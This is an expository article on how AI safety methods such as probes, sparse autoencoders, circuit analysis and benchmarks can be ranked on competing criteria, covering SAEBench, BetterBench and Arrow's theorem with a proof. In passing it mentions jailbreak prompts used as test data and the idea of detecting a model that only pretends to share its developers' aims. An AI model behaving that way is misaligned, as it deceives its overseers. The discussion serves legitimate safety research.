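# Ranking AI safety methods on several competing criteria

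## What it means to rank safety methods coherently

AI safety research tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, and much of it consists of building tools to examine those systems. Two large families of these tools are interpretability methods and evaluation methods. Researchers use interpretability methods to look at the numbers a model computes internally on the way to an answer and try to make its workings understandable to people. Evaluation methods mostly work from outside the model, with testers giving it tasks and recording what it does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after its release.

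One example of an evaluation is testing whether a model can help someone develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies ran such tests before releasing new models. The companies could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help a novice develop such a weapon, and released them with additional safeguards. An example of an interpretability method is a monitor that reads a chatbot's internal activity while it processes a request, and flags requests for help with something harmful even when their wording disguises them.

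### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

Three interpretability methods often appear in comparisons. All three use the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers that a neural network computes at each layer as it processes text.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build a linear probe, researchers label a set of examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts. They run the model on each one, save the list of activations x at some layer, and fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is positive for the harmful prompts and negative for the harmless ones. This takes little compute, but the probe only tests for the property that the researchers chose in advance.

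A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as a shallow network with a single hidden layer, which researchers train on the saved activations of a model whose own weights stay fixed. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a test suite for SAEs, give the basic form. An encoder turns the activations x into a longer list h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original as x̂ = W_D h + b_D. Training minimises

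‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second sums the sizes of the entries of h, which pushes most of them to zero. The few entries that remain active are the features, and ideally each corresponds to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone of voice. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for sparsity, so the method involves a trade-off between two criteria even before anyone compares it with another method.

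Circuit analysis is more ambitious. Researchers look for the part of a network, drawn as a graph of components and connections, that carries out a particular task. One well-known circuit identifies indirect objects, which lets a model finish "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to" with "Mary". Finding circuits still takes a lot of labour. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes probing, which can show whether activations encode a property, from circuit analysis, which is used to find the algorithm that leads from the input to the behaviour. SAE features can supply the vocabulary for describing a circuit. The three methods are therefore not straightforward rivals, and asking which is best makes sense only for a job that all of them could do.

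### Why people want an overall ranking

Developers have to decide where to put their researchers. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had put a lot of work into SAEs and wanted to know whether it was producing useful results. They tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's safeguards) unlike those in the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe limited to one SAE feature failed to fit the training data. A probe with about twenty features did fit, but it was distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts, and further SAE training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team scaled back its fundamental research on SAEs.

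The team based that decision on more than one experiment and did not conclude that SAEs were useless. SAE features had helped it notice accidental formatting differences between its harmful and harmless prompts, which a probe could have exploited. Even this advantage is uncertain. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from simpler tools for finding spurious correlations and poor data, though it leaves open that SAEs may be useful for other tasks.

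Funders face the same problem on a larger scale. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate research areas from a list of 105 for importance and tractability, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Tractability meant how much progress an extra $10 million over two years would bring. The researchers ranked the areas by a "promise" score, the product of the two average ratings. They worried that without an explicit ranking, money and attention would flow to the most visible laboratories and the prevailing lines of research.

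Researchers need some way to choose between competing explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a list of virtues for judging explanations of neural networks. It describes a case in which two groups studied the same algorithmic task and arrived at apparently valid but incompatible mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that without agreed criteria, researchers can only suspend judgement or fall back on personal preference.

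### A small score table

Suppose a laboratory compares three methods for explaining one behaviour of a model. The numbers are invented.

| Method | Faithfulness (0–100, higher is better) | Simplicity (0–10, higher is better) | Cost (researcher-days, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit analysis | 80 | 6 | 20 |
| Probe | 70 | 3 | 2 |
| SAE | 60 | 8 | 5 |

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Simplicity is a panel's rating of how easily a person can understand the explanation. The probe scores poorly on simplicity because its weights are thousands of unlabelled numbers. Each column is a criterion, a way one method can be better or worse than another, and the whole array is a score table.

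If the laboratory keeps only the order within each column, it has a profile, a list of rankings with one ranking per criterion:

- Faithfulness: circuit analysis, probe, SAE
- Simplicity: SAE, circuit analysis, probe
- Cost: probe, SAE, circuit analysis

An overall ranking orders all the methods from best to worst, possibly with ties. An aggregation rule is a procedure that produces an overall ranking from a profile or a score table. One such rule orders methods by their total score, and another, the average-rank rule, orders them by their mean position across the criteria.

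One method dominates another when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A second probe that was as faithful and simple as the first but took three days would be dominated, and no sensible rule would rank it ahead. None of the three methods in the table dominates another, because each is best on one criterion and worst on another. Any overall order therefore has to weigh gains on one criterion against losses on another.

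### Good enough, best, and fully ranked

People who ask for a ranking often just need to know whether a method is good enough for their purpose, which depends only on that method and a threshold. If the laboratory needs a faithfulness of at least 65 and has ten days, the probe passes and the other two fail, and nobody has to decide how to trade points of faithfulness against days. Smith and colleagues make a related point about interpretability, that a decent approximation of a model's computation might be enough to detect a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, even if researchers can't find the true features. The Google DeepMind team later turned this attitude into a working rule, as part of a change of direction that Nanda (2025) described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to start with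 the simplest methods and add complexity only when those have failed. A team that follows this advice needs to order methods by simplicity and set a pass mark, but it doesn't need an overall ranking.

Finding the best method only requires comparing it with each of the others. For example, a fourth method with a faithfulness of 85 and a simplicity of 9 that took one day would dominate the three in the table. It would be the best even if those three were hard to rank against each other.

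A full ranking is the most demanding option because it requires deciding how every pair of methods compares. Funders who spread a budget over dozens of research areas and organisers of public leaderboards may want one, but a laboratory choosing one tool for next month usually does not.

### Coherent, arbitrary and value-dependent rankings

An overall ranking of safety methods is coherent if it meets three requirements:

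1. It has no cycles.
2. It does not change with irrelevant facts, such as the units of measurement or the presence of a third method.
3. It follows from the scores together with openly stated priorities.

A cycle is an overall verdict in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The invented table produces one if the laboratory lets a majority of the criteria decide each pair. Circuit analysis beats the probe on faithfulness and simplicity. The probe beats the SAE on faithfulness and cost. The SAE beats circuit analysis on simplicity and cost. Every method loses to another, so the verdict gives no best method and no order. Changing the rule removes this cycle, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn every possible profile into an overall ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) discusses this result.

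Adding up scores never creates a cycle, since it gives each method a single number, but it can break the requirement about irrelevant facts. Suppose the laboratory adds faithfulness and simplicity and subtracts cost. The ranking then depends on the unit of cost, even though the methods stay the same. With cost in days, the probe comes first with 71, followed by circuit analysis with 66 and the SAE with 63. With cost in five-day working weeks, circuit analysis comes first with 82, followed by the probe with 72.6 and the SAE with 67. With cost in hours, at eight to the day, circuit analysis comes last.

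The average-rank rule uses only the order within each column, so changing units doesn't affect the ranking, but adding or removing a method can. With all three methods in the table, each has an average rank of 2, so they tie. Removing the SAE puts circuit analysis ahead of the probe, with an average of 1.33 against 1.67, although neither method's scores have changed. The idea that a third method should never affect how the other two rank is more open to dispute than the idea that units shouldn't, because a third method's results can reveal something about how hard a test was.

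A ranking can avoid both of these faults and still be worthless. Alphabetical order, for example, has no cycles and does not change with the units or with which other methods are included, but it has no connection to the scores or to what anyone wants from the methods. An unexplained "overall grade" may be little better, because even if its makers had priorities, a reader cannot check that the grade follows from them.

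A ranking is arbitrary, as the term is used here, if it changes with irrelevant facts or does not follow from the scores and openly stated priorities. The majority verdict above is incoherent because it is not an order, but it is not arbitrary by this definition. It follows from the scores by a stated rule, and changing the units or removing a method would not change the result for any remaining pair.

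A ranking can depend on a laboratory's values and still be coherent. Suppose one laboratory ignores simplicity and treats a point of faithfulness as worth one researcher-day. It ranks the probe first, with 70 − 2 = 68, then circuit analysis with 60 and the SAE with 55. If it measures time in weeks instead, its exchange rate becomes five points per week and the order stays the same. A second laboratory, with more staff and more worrying models, treats a point as worth four days. Its scores are 75 for circuit analysis, 69.5 for the probe and 58.75 for the SAE. The laboratories disagree because circuit analysis is ten points more faithful than the probe but takes eighteen more days, so it ranks higher only if a point is worth more than 1.8 days. Both laboratories rank the SAE below the probe, which is better on both remaining criteria.

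The raw sums also had this problem. Anyone who adds the columns as they stand adopts an exchange rate without choosing it. One point equals a day or a week, depending on which unit someone happened to record. The same sum would be acceptable if a laboratory valued a point and a day equally and said so.

People often use the word "arbitrary" more broadly. Karvonen and colleagues decline to merge their metrics into one score, partly because this would take "arbitrary weighting choices". One of their reasons is that users of SAEs want different things. That is a good argument against a single ranking for everybody, but each user can still set weights for her own purpose and rank accordingly.

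Stating the priorities behind a ranking lets other people check it and redo it with priorities of their own. The stated priorities may still be unwise, and a laboratory could pick its exchange rate after seeing which method that rate favours. Readers can check and redo the ranking in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, who define both criteria, print the two average ratings beside the product, and explain that they multiplied the ratings because an area should do well on both to deserve priority. For funders who can spend more or wait longer, they also list separately eight areas that experts rated as highly important but not tractable at the $10 million scale, some of which concern understanding models in depth.

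Multiplying the scores instead of adding them affects the order near the top of their list. Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks averaged 4.67 for importance and 4.33 for tractability, while evaluations of deception and related behaviour averaged 4.75 and 4.25. Both pairs add up to 9, so addition would have produced a tie. Multiplication favours the more even pair, 20.22 to 20.19, which is consistent with the stated reason for using it. But each average comes from only three or four raters, so the gap is far too small to guide a grant.

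## Frameworks that score interpretability and evaluation methods

Published frameworks for comparing safety methods use far more criteria than the three in the invented table. Some provide only a table of scores and leave the verdict to the reader, while others also give an overall number. The main examples cover explanations of neural networks, SAEs, and benchmarks, which are the standardised tests that make up a large part of AI evaluation.

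### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take up a question from the philosophy of science, how a scientist should choose between competing theories. They list explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Researchers can use these virtues to choose among valid explanations. A valid explanation concerns the network itself, refers to things that exist inside it, traces a causal chain step by step and makes predictions that could turn out false.

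The virtues come from four accounts of explanation. On the Bayesian account, an explanation is a hypothesis, and its virtues are whatever should raise someone's confidence in it. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as criteria for choosing between theories. The physicist David Deutsch adopted Karl Popper's requirement that theories be falsifiable and added that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning nobody can easily adjust its details to fit whatever happens. On Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's nomological account, an explanation should appeal to general laws.

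Many of the virtues have formulas. Let E be an explanation, x the observations researchers had when they built it, and xᵢ a single observation. 𝔼 is the average over the data one would expect if E were true.

- Accuracy: Acc(E) = P(x | E), the probability that the explanation gives to the observations.
- Descriptiveness: Desc(E) = Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | E), how well it predicts each observation separately.
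- Co-explanation: CoEx(E) = log Acc(E) − Desc(E), how much it gains by predicting the observations together.
- Precision: Prec(E) = 𝔼[log P(x | E)], how narrow its predictions are.
- Power: Power(E) = 𝔼[Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | E)], how narrow they are for each observation separately.
- Unification: Unif(E) = Prec(E) − Power(E), how much of the narrowness comes from linking observations.

Suppose a model answers two related questions correctly. One explanation is that a single component handles both questions and works half the time, so the answers are always both right or both wrong. Another is that two independent components each work half the time. Both explanations give each right answer a probability of 1/2, so both have a descriptiveness of −2, using base-2 logarithms. But the first explanation gives the pair of right answers a probability of 1/2, and the second gives it 1/4. Their log accuracies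 are −1 and −2, so their co-explanation values are 1 and 0.

Precision, power and unification use this calculation without the real data. A precise explanation assigns high probability to a few outcomes. The single-component explanation is more precise than its rival (−1 against −2), but its accuracy would have been zero if the model had got one question right and the other wrong. Fruitfulness applies the accuracy formula to data that the researchers did not have when they built the explanation.

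Simplicity has three measures, and lower is better on each. Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation, conciseness is the length of its description in bits, and complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. The measures can disagree, since two elaborate features may take more bits to describe than five plain ones. SAE training usually favors a form of parsimony by keeping the number of active features low. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that switching to description length solved several problems, including how to choose the number of features in a principled way. Anyone scoring methods on simplicity has to pick a measure first, and the ranking may depend on that choice.

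Hard-to-varyness combines accuracy with complexity:

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where k(E) is the chosen measure of complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises hv. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an illustration from Deutsch. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter visits the underworld, and a storyteller could replace every character without changing the predicted seasons. The explanation from the tilt of the Earth's axis has no such spare parts. This test is pass or fail, so it cannot order two explanations that both pass, even if one has a much higher hv.

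Ayonrinde and Jaburi then mark four methods on fourteen virtues. Besides SAEs and circuits, they include clustering, which sorts a model's inputs or activations into groups and uses a typical member to stand for each group. The fourth method, compact proofs, turns an explanation into a mathematical proof that the model's accuracy is at least a certain figure. A good explanation allows a proof that gives a figure close to the true accuracy and takes little computation to check. The marks have three levels, for considering a virtue well, moderately or poorly. Three of the rows are:

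| Virtue | Clustering | SAEs | Circuits | Compact proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-mechanistic | Poorly | Moderately | Well | Well |
| Falsifiable | Well | Well | Well | Well |
| Nomological | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly | Moderately |

The marks record how well a method takes a virtue into account, not how much of that virtue its explanations have. For accuracy, the top mark goes to methods that measure errors and reward explanations for reducing them, so a method could earn it even if its explanations of large models were usually inaccurate. Of the four methods, clustering, SAEs and circuit analysis produce explanations, whereas compact proofs test explanations that came from elsewhere.

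Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat falsifiability and a causal mechanism as essential virtues, since an explanation without them is not valid. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and hard-to-varyness the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations. They call compact proofs promising because the method takes many of the virtues into account, but they give no rule for turning the table's marks into a ranking. They also note that nobody yet knows how to get informative proofs for much larger models. This is a serious drawback for a laboratory, but the table has no row for it because the virtues concern truth and not the resources a method needs.

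### SAEBench

SAE developers used to compare designs mainly on the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, which is how accurately an SAE rebuilds activations with a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues doubted that progress on this trade-off made SAEs more useful. In theory, an SAE with unlimited features could rebuild every activation perfectly with one active feature at a time and still tell researchers nothing about the model. They therefore chose eight metrics to cover four capabilities:

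| Capability | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | How well one or a few features predict a labelled concept, such as sentiment |
| Concept detection | Feature absorption | How far a general feature misses cases because more specific features have taken them over |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | How well a language model can predict, from a written description, which texts activate a feature |
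| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the SAE's output replaces its activations |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Whether changing features alters one fact and leaves related facts alone |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes hazardous biology knowledge and spares other knowledge |
| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting features stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue |
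| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one concept's features harms the detection of that concept only |

Loss recovered is (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀), where each H is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. H_orig is the error with the model's own activations, H* is the error with the SAE's version of them, and H₀ is the error with the activations set to zero. If H_orig were 2, H* were 2.4 and H₀ were 10, the SAE would score 0.95.

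Some of the metrics combine several criteria. In a RAVEL test, researchers might try to make a model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended change succeeds and how well the model's other answers are preserved. An SAE that usually makes the intended change but disrupts other answers can therefore get the same score as one that often fails to make the change but leaves other answers intact. Karvonen and colleagues choose not to combine the eight metrics, but they accept RAVEL's equal weighting of these two criteria.

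SAEBench trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of seven designs, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. It also varied the average number of active features from about 20 to 1,000, because many of the metrics depend strongly on sparsity. Someone who compared a sparse SAE of one design with a dense SAE of another could mistake an effect of sparsity for an effect of the design.

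With between 40 and 200 active features, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific features together in a hierarchy, did best on five of the eight metrics: sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. They did worse than TopK and BatchTopK on the older trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, where they came fifth out of seven with fewer than 100 active features. A developer who compared designs only on that trade-off would probably not have chosen Matryoshka SAEs.

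With more than 200 active features, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the others. Their advantage on spurious correlation removal appeared in Gemma-2-2B, the study's main model, but not in the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents the tested concepts less well. The original ReLU design did worst on loss recovered, but its versions with more than 200 active features scored best on sparse probing with one feature. Scores on that metric were close together, however. A 2026 audit of SAEBench has since examined how reliable its metrics are.

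SAEBench has no overall score. Besides the objection to arbitrary weights, Karvonen and colleagues point out that the metrics differ in scale and noise. They do recommend 50 to 150 active features as a reasonable compromise across most metrics. Fewer active features often make an SAE easier to interpret, and more of them improve reconstruction, so a middle range is plausible. But more than 400 worked better on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation. A researcher who mainly wants to change one concept without disturbing others might therefore do better above the recommended range, and Karvonen and colleagues don't say how much of a gain on one metric would justify a loss on another.

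### BetterBench and later ratings of benchmarks

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scores 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria covering their design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. The team interviewed more than twenty policymakers, developers, users and researchers in drawing up the criteria. One design criterion is that developers report how well people do on the test, and one for implementation is that they supply a script for replicating the results. A benchmark gets 15 points for meeting a criterion fully, 10 for meeting it partly, 5 if its developers only acknowledge the issue, and 0 otherwise. At least two team members reviewed each benchmark and had to agree on its scores.

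MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, had the lowest average score, 5.5. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, had 11.0, above the 10 points that Reuel and colleagues consider reasonably good. Developers of several leading models had reported results on both tests without mentioning the difference in quality. The review also found that 14 of the 24 benchmarks had neither repeated runs of the same model nor any estimate of uncertainty, so users could not tell whether a small gap between two models was real.

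A high score on these criteria does not show that a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure. Reuel and colleagues did not assess this because it would take experts in each subject. They also gave every criterion within a stage the same weight, and they admit that a developer could collect points by meeting the easy ones. They point out that such a benchmark would still be better than one that met no criteria. But a benchmark with a contact address, a licence and a quick-start guide could rank above one whose developers had spent the same effort on measuring uncertainty.

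BetterBench's website still describes 46 criteria and 24 benchmarks and invites new submissions. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), including Reuel, present BenchRisk, a framework for people who use benchmark results to make decisions, such as whether a model is safe to deploy. They list 57 ways a benchmark could mislead these users and 196 measures that would reduce the risk.

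Each problem has a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1, and its risk is the product of the two. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like may tune their models to it. McGregor and colleagues give this problem a severity of 0.8. The makers of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restrict such runs, and McGregor and colleagues judge that this lowers the likelihood from 1 to 0.3. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24, and AILuminate receives the difference, 0.56 points. McGregor and colleagues add up the points separately for five dimensions: comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity.

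These numbers depend on judgement. Five co-authors independently scored one benchmark, and all five agreed on 117 of the 196 measures. Whether a measure is an improvement can also depend on the user. Keeping a test set private makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but a public one may help researchers make faster progress. McGregor and colleagues therefore recommend their measures only for benchmarks that people will use to make real-world decisions.

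### From score table to verdict

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that, all else equal, researchers should prefer explanations with more of the virtues. This settles cases where one explanation is at least as good on every virtue and better on at least one, but in most hard cases each explanation is better on different virtues. One of their examples shows that counting virtues would not be enough. The "straightforward explanation" of a network's answer is a complete record of the computation that produced it. By their assessment, it has seven of the fourteen virtues, including accuracy and both essential ones. They still judge it a poor explanation, mainly because it is as complicated as the network.

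It also lacks all three of the virtues that Ayonrinde and Jaburi flag as most important, so prioritizing those three gives the right verdict here. Doing so would not settle a choice between a simple explanation that predicts nothing new and a complicated one that does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers with different purposes may make different trade-offs. Another flaw in counting all fourteen virtues is that it would credit the same success twice, once as a total and again in its parts. Under their formulas, log accuracy is exactly the sum of descriptiveness and co-explanation, and precision is the sum of power and unification.

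Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight metrics in SAEBench, but this count depends on how many metrics Karvonen and colleagues used for each capability. Matryoshka SAEs led on both metrics for concept detection and three of the four for disentanglement, but not on the single metrics for interpretability and reconstruction. Counting by capability would give them two out of four. If SAEBench had used four metrics for reconstruction and one for disentanglement, the count of metrics might have favoured another design, even with the same SAEs.

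BetterBench has a similar problem, even though Reuel and colleagues do state a rule for part of the way. They keep the design score separate and combine the other three stages into a usability score:

S_U = Σₖ nₖsₖ / Σₖ nₖ.

Both sums run over implementation, documentation and maintenance. For each stage k, sₖ is the benchmark's average score and nₖ is the number of criteria that apply to it. The result is the average over all applicable criteria, so a stage with more criteria counts for more. Suppose ten criteria apply in implementation, ten in documentation and three in maintenance. Benchmark A averages 5, 12 and 5 on the three stages, and benchmark B averages 6, 7.5 and 15. A has the higher usability score, 8.04 against 7.83. If the stages counted equally, B would score higher, 9.5 against 7.33. Either weighting could be reasonable, but having more criteria is a weak reason for a stage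 to count for more.

Users of BetterBench have to weigh usability against design. Benchmarks that scored well on one tended to score well on the other, with a correlation of 0.69, but a benchmark can still do well on one and poorly on the other. BetterBench's public database shows an overall rating of one to three stars next to the two scores, but doesn't explain there how the scores determine the stars.

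Later authors disagree about whether to give an overall number. *Benchmark^2* (2026) combines three measures of benchmark quality in a weighted sum, while *BenchBench* (2026) advises researchers to "prefer matrix views to single numbers". *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks 158 benchmarks by a single number and calculates its weights from the data to try to avoid subjective ones. Its three criteria are how well a benchmark separates models (weighted 32.63%), how much room for improvement it leaves (35.74%), and how widely developers of capable models use it (31.63%). A criterion gets more weight if the benchmarks differ more on it and if it overlaps less with the other criteria.

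Although these weights are nearly equal, they affect the order near the top. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, comes third with 0.5857, and BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, comes fourth with 0.5845. With exactly equal weights, BrowseComp would be ahead by 0.593 to 0.587. The calculated weights favour SimpleQA, which leaves more room for improvement, over the more widely used BrowseComp because of how the scores of all 158 benchmarks are spread. That spread is no reason for someone choosing a benchmark to care more about room for improvement than about wide use.

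## Arrow's theorem with criteria in place of voters

A laboratory that cannot justify any particular weights might try to avoid them by ignoring the sizes of the scores and using only the order of the methods on each criterion. The obvious procedure is to rank one method above another if it does better on a majority of the criteria, but this produced a cycle in the invented table. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that the same thing can happen with voters and candidates.

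### A cycle with three methods and three criteria

In the invented table of three methods, let A stand for circuit analysis, B for the probe and C for the SAE, and let "cheapness" mean low cost. The profile is:

| Place | Faithfulness | Simplicity | Cheapness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | C | B |
| Second | B | A | C |
| Third | C | B | A |

Counting the criteria on each side of each pair gives:

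| Pair | Criteria for the winner | Criterion against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Faithfulness, simplicity | Cheapness | A wins 2–1 |
| B and C | Faithfulness, cheapness | Simplicity | B wins 2–1 |
| C and A | Simplicity, cheapness | Faithfulness | C wins 2–1 |

Three criteria can rank three methods without ties in 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. Real results are not random draws from these 216, however, and *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found cycles in most subjects of a widely used language-model benchmark.

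A cycle causes problems even for a laboratory that never publishes a ranking. Suppose it compares two tools, keeps the winner and later compares that with the third. If it starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, it ends up with A, and if it starts with C and A, it ends up with B. In each case, the tool left out of the first comparison wins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow later gave this kind of path dependence as a reason for requiring an overall ranking without cycles.

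The laboratory could instead declare a tie whenever the criteria split two to one. This seems fair in the profile above, where A, B and C all tie, but it fails in others. Suppose that faithfulness and simplicity both rank the methods A, B, C, while cheapness ranks them C, A, B. A and C tie, and so do B and C, so a consistent ranking must also put A level with B, even though A is better than B on all three criteria. Letting the minority win each split also fails, since it only reverses the direction of the original cycle. So the laboratory cannot settle each pair just by counting the criteria on each side. Arrow's theorem also covers methods that give some criteria more influence than others or use different rules for different pairs.

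### The theorem

Let X be a set of methods and n the number of criteria. Each criterion i supplies a weak ordering Rᵢ of X, which is a ranking that may contain ties. A weak ordering is complete: of any two methods, at least one is as good as the other. It is also transitive: if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. The profile is then ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩, and the aggregation rule f turns it into an overall verdict on every pair of methods. The conditions, in the form that is now standard, are:

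- **Unrestricted domain:** f gives a verdict for every possible list of n weak orderings of X.
- **Ordering:** the overall verdict is always a weak ordering of X, so it is complete and transitive.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every criterion ranks x strictly above y, f ranks x strictly above y.
- **Independence:** if two profiles agree, criterion by criterion, on whether x is above y, below it or level with it, then f gives the same verdict on x and y in both.
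- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no criterion d such that, in every profile and for every pair, f ranks x strictly above y whenever d does.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions if X contains at least three methods and there are finitely many criteria, but at least two.

The first condition is very demanding. Three methods have 13 weak orderings, so with three criteria f must produce a ranking for each of 13³ = 2,197 profiles. The last condition rules out a dictator. Other criteria can still influence the ranking under a dictator, but only between methods that the dictator ranks as tied. Arrow called the conditions "value judgments" and did not present any of them as self-evident.

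Dropping any one of the five makes the other four achievable. With three methods and three criteria, each of these rules breaks only the condition beside it:

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Majority of the criteria on each pair | Ordering |
| Average rank | Independence |
| Faithfulness first, then simplicity and cheapness to break ties | Non-dictatorship |
| Alphabetical order | Weak Pareto |
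| Majority, used only when most criteria give the same strict ranking | Unrestricted domain |

Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, restate the theorem in a form closer to Condorcet's example. Any rule that gives a verdict on every pair and meets the conditions other than ordering must produce a cycle for some profile. They prove that, even with twenty methods, for some profile the cycle runs through all of them rather than only a few in the middle of the field, so none of them beats all the others.

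### The proof

The proof shows that under any rule that meets the first four conditions, one criterion must be a dictator. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (Miku, 2022) gives a short version that follows the economist Amartya Sen. Both of its steps use the idea of a deciding set.

A set D of criteria decides x over y if f ranks x above y in every profile where all criteria in D do, regardless of how the other criteria rank them. Weak Pareto implies that the set of all criteria decides every pair.

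**Step 1: a set that decides one pair decides every pair.** Suppose D decides A over B. Take a profile in which every criterion in D has the order A, B, C, and every other criterion ranks B above C but may place A anywhere. The overall ranking puts A above B because D decides that pair, and B above C by weak Pareto. It therefore puts A above C by transitivity.

The criteria outside D could rank A above C, below it or level with it. So for any profile in which D ranks A above C, there is a profile of the kind just described with the same rankings of A and C. By independence, the overall ranking must order A and C the same way in both profiles, so D decides A over C.

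A similar argument shows that D decides C over B. Here every criterion ranks C above A, those in D also rank A above B, and the others may place B anywhere. Each argument replaces one method in the pair with a third. Repeating them from A over B shows that D decides A over C, then B over C, and then B over A. D therefore decides every pair, however many methods there are. The *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) call this step the contagion lemma.

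**Step 2: a deciding set with several criteria contains a smaller one.** Suppose D decides every pair and has at least two criteria. Split it into two smaller sets, D₁ and D₂. If D₁ decides A over C, then by step 1 it decides every pair, so D₁ is the smaller deciding set.

If D₁ does not decide A over C, there is some profile in which every criterion in D₁ ranks A above C, but the overall ranking puts C above A or level with it. Keep the order of A and C on every criterion and move only B:

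- on the criteria in D₁, put B anywhere below A;
- on the criteria in D₂, put B below both A and C;
- on any criteria outside D, put B anywhere.

By independence, C still ranks at least as high as A overall. Every criterion in D now ranks A above B, so A ranks above B overall. By transitivity, C ranks above B overall. Only the criteria in D₂ had to rank C above B, and the others could have ranked those two methods in any order. By independence, D₂ therefore decides C over B, and by step 1 it decides every pair.

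The rest of the proof splits the set of criteria repeatedly, each time keeping a part that decides every pair, until only one criterion is left. With faithfulness, simplicity and cheapness, two splits are enough. If faithfulness does not decide every pair by itself, simplicity and cheapness do so together, and then one of those two does so alone. The remaining criterion is a dictator, which the fifth condition forbids.

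The proof doesn't assume that the criteria have equal influence, so weighting them unequally doesn't avoid the theorem for a rule that meets the other conditions. Allowing ties in the overall ranking doesn't avoid it either, because the *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* prove that, with three or more alternatives and no ties in the individual rankings, a rule that meets weak Pareto and independence never produces an overall tie.

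### From voters to Kuhn's criteria

Arrow wrote about societies and their members, but his proof doesn't require the rankings to come from people. In 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May used the theorem to explain why one person's preferences can form a cycle when she judges options by several criteria. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011), Okasha applied it to the criteria scientists use to choose between theories.

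Kuhn held that his five criteria do not amount to an algorithm for choosing a theory, because the criteria are ambiguous and scientists who agree on them may still weight them differently. Simplicity, for example, is ambiguous because Copernicus's astronomy used simpler mathematics than Ptolemy's but took just as much labour to predict a planet's position. Okasha replies that splitting simplicity into two criteria, mathematical economy and ease of computation, can remove this ambiguity. That leaves more criteria to weigh against one another, so he treats weighting as the more basic problem.

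Okasha then replaces each of Arrow's voters with a criterion. One ranking orders the theories from simplest to most complicated, another orders them from most to least accurate, and a "theory choice rule" combines these rankings into an overall one. If Arrow's conditions are reasonable for such a rule, no acceptable rule exists when there are three or more theories.

This differs from Kuhn's conclusion, although both could be expressed as "there is no algorithm". Kuhn thought there were many acceptable algorithms and no neutral way to choose between them, whereas no algorithm satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. If many algorithms are acceptable, someone can look for further requirements to narrow them down, or accept that two rational scientists may use different ones. Neither response helps if the existing requirements already exclude every algorithm.

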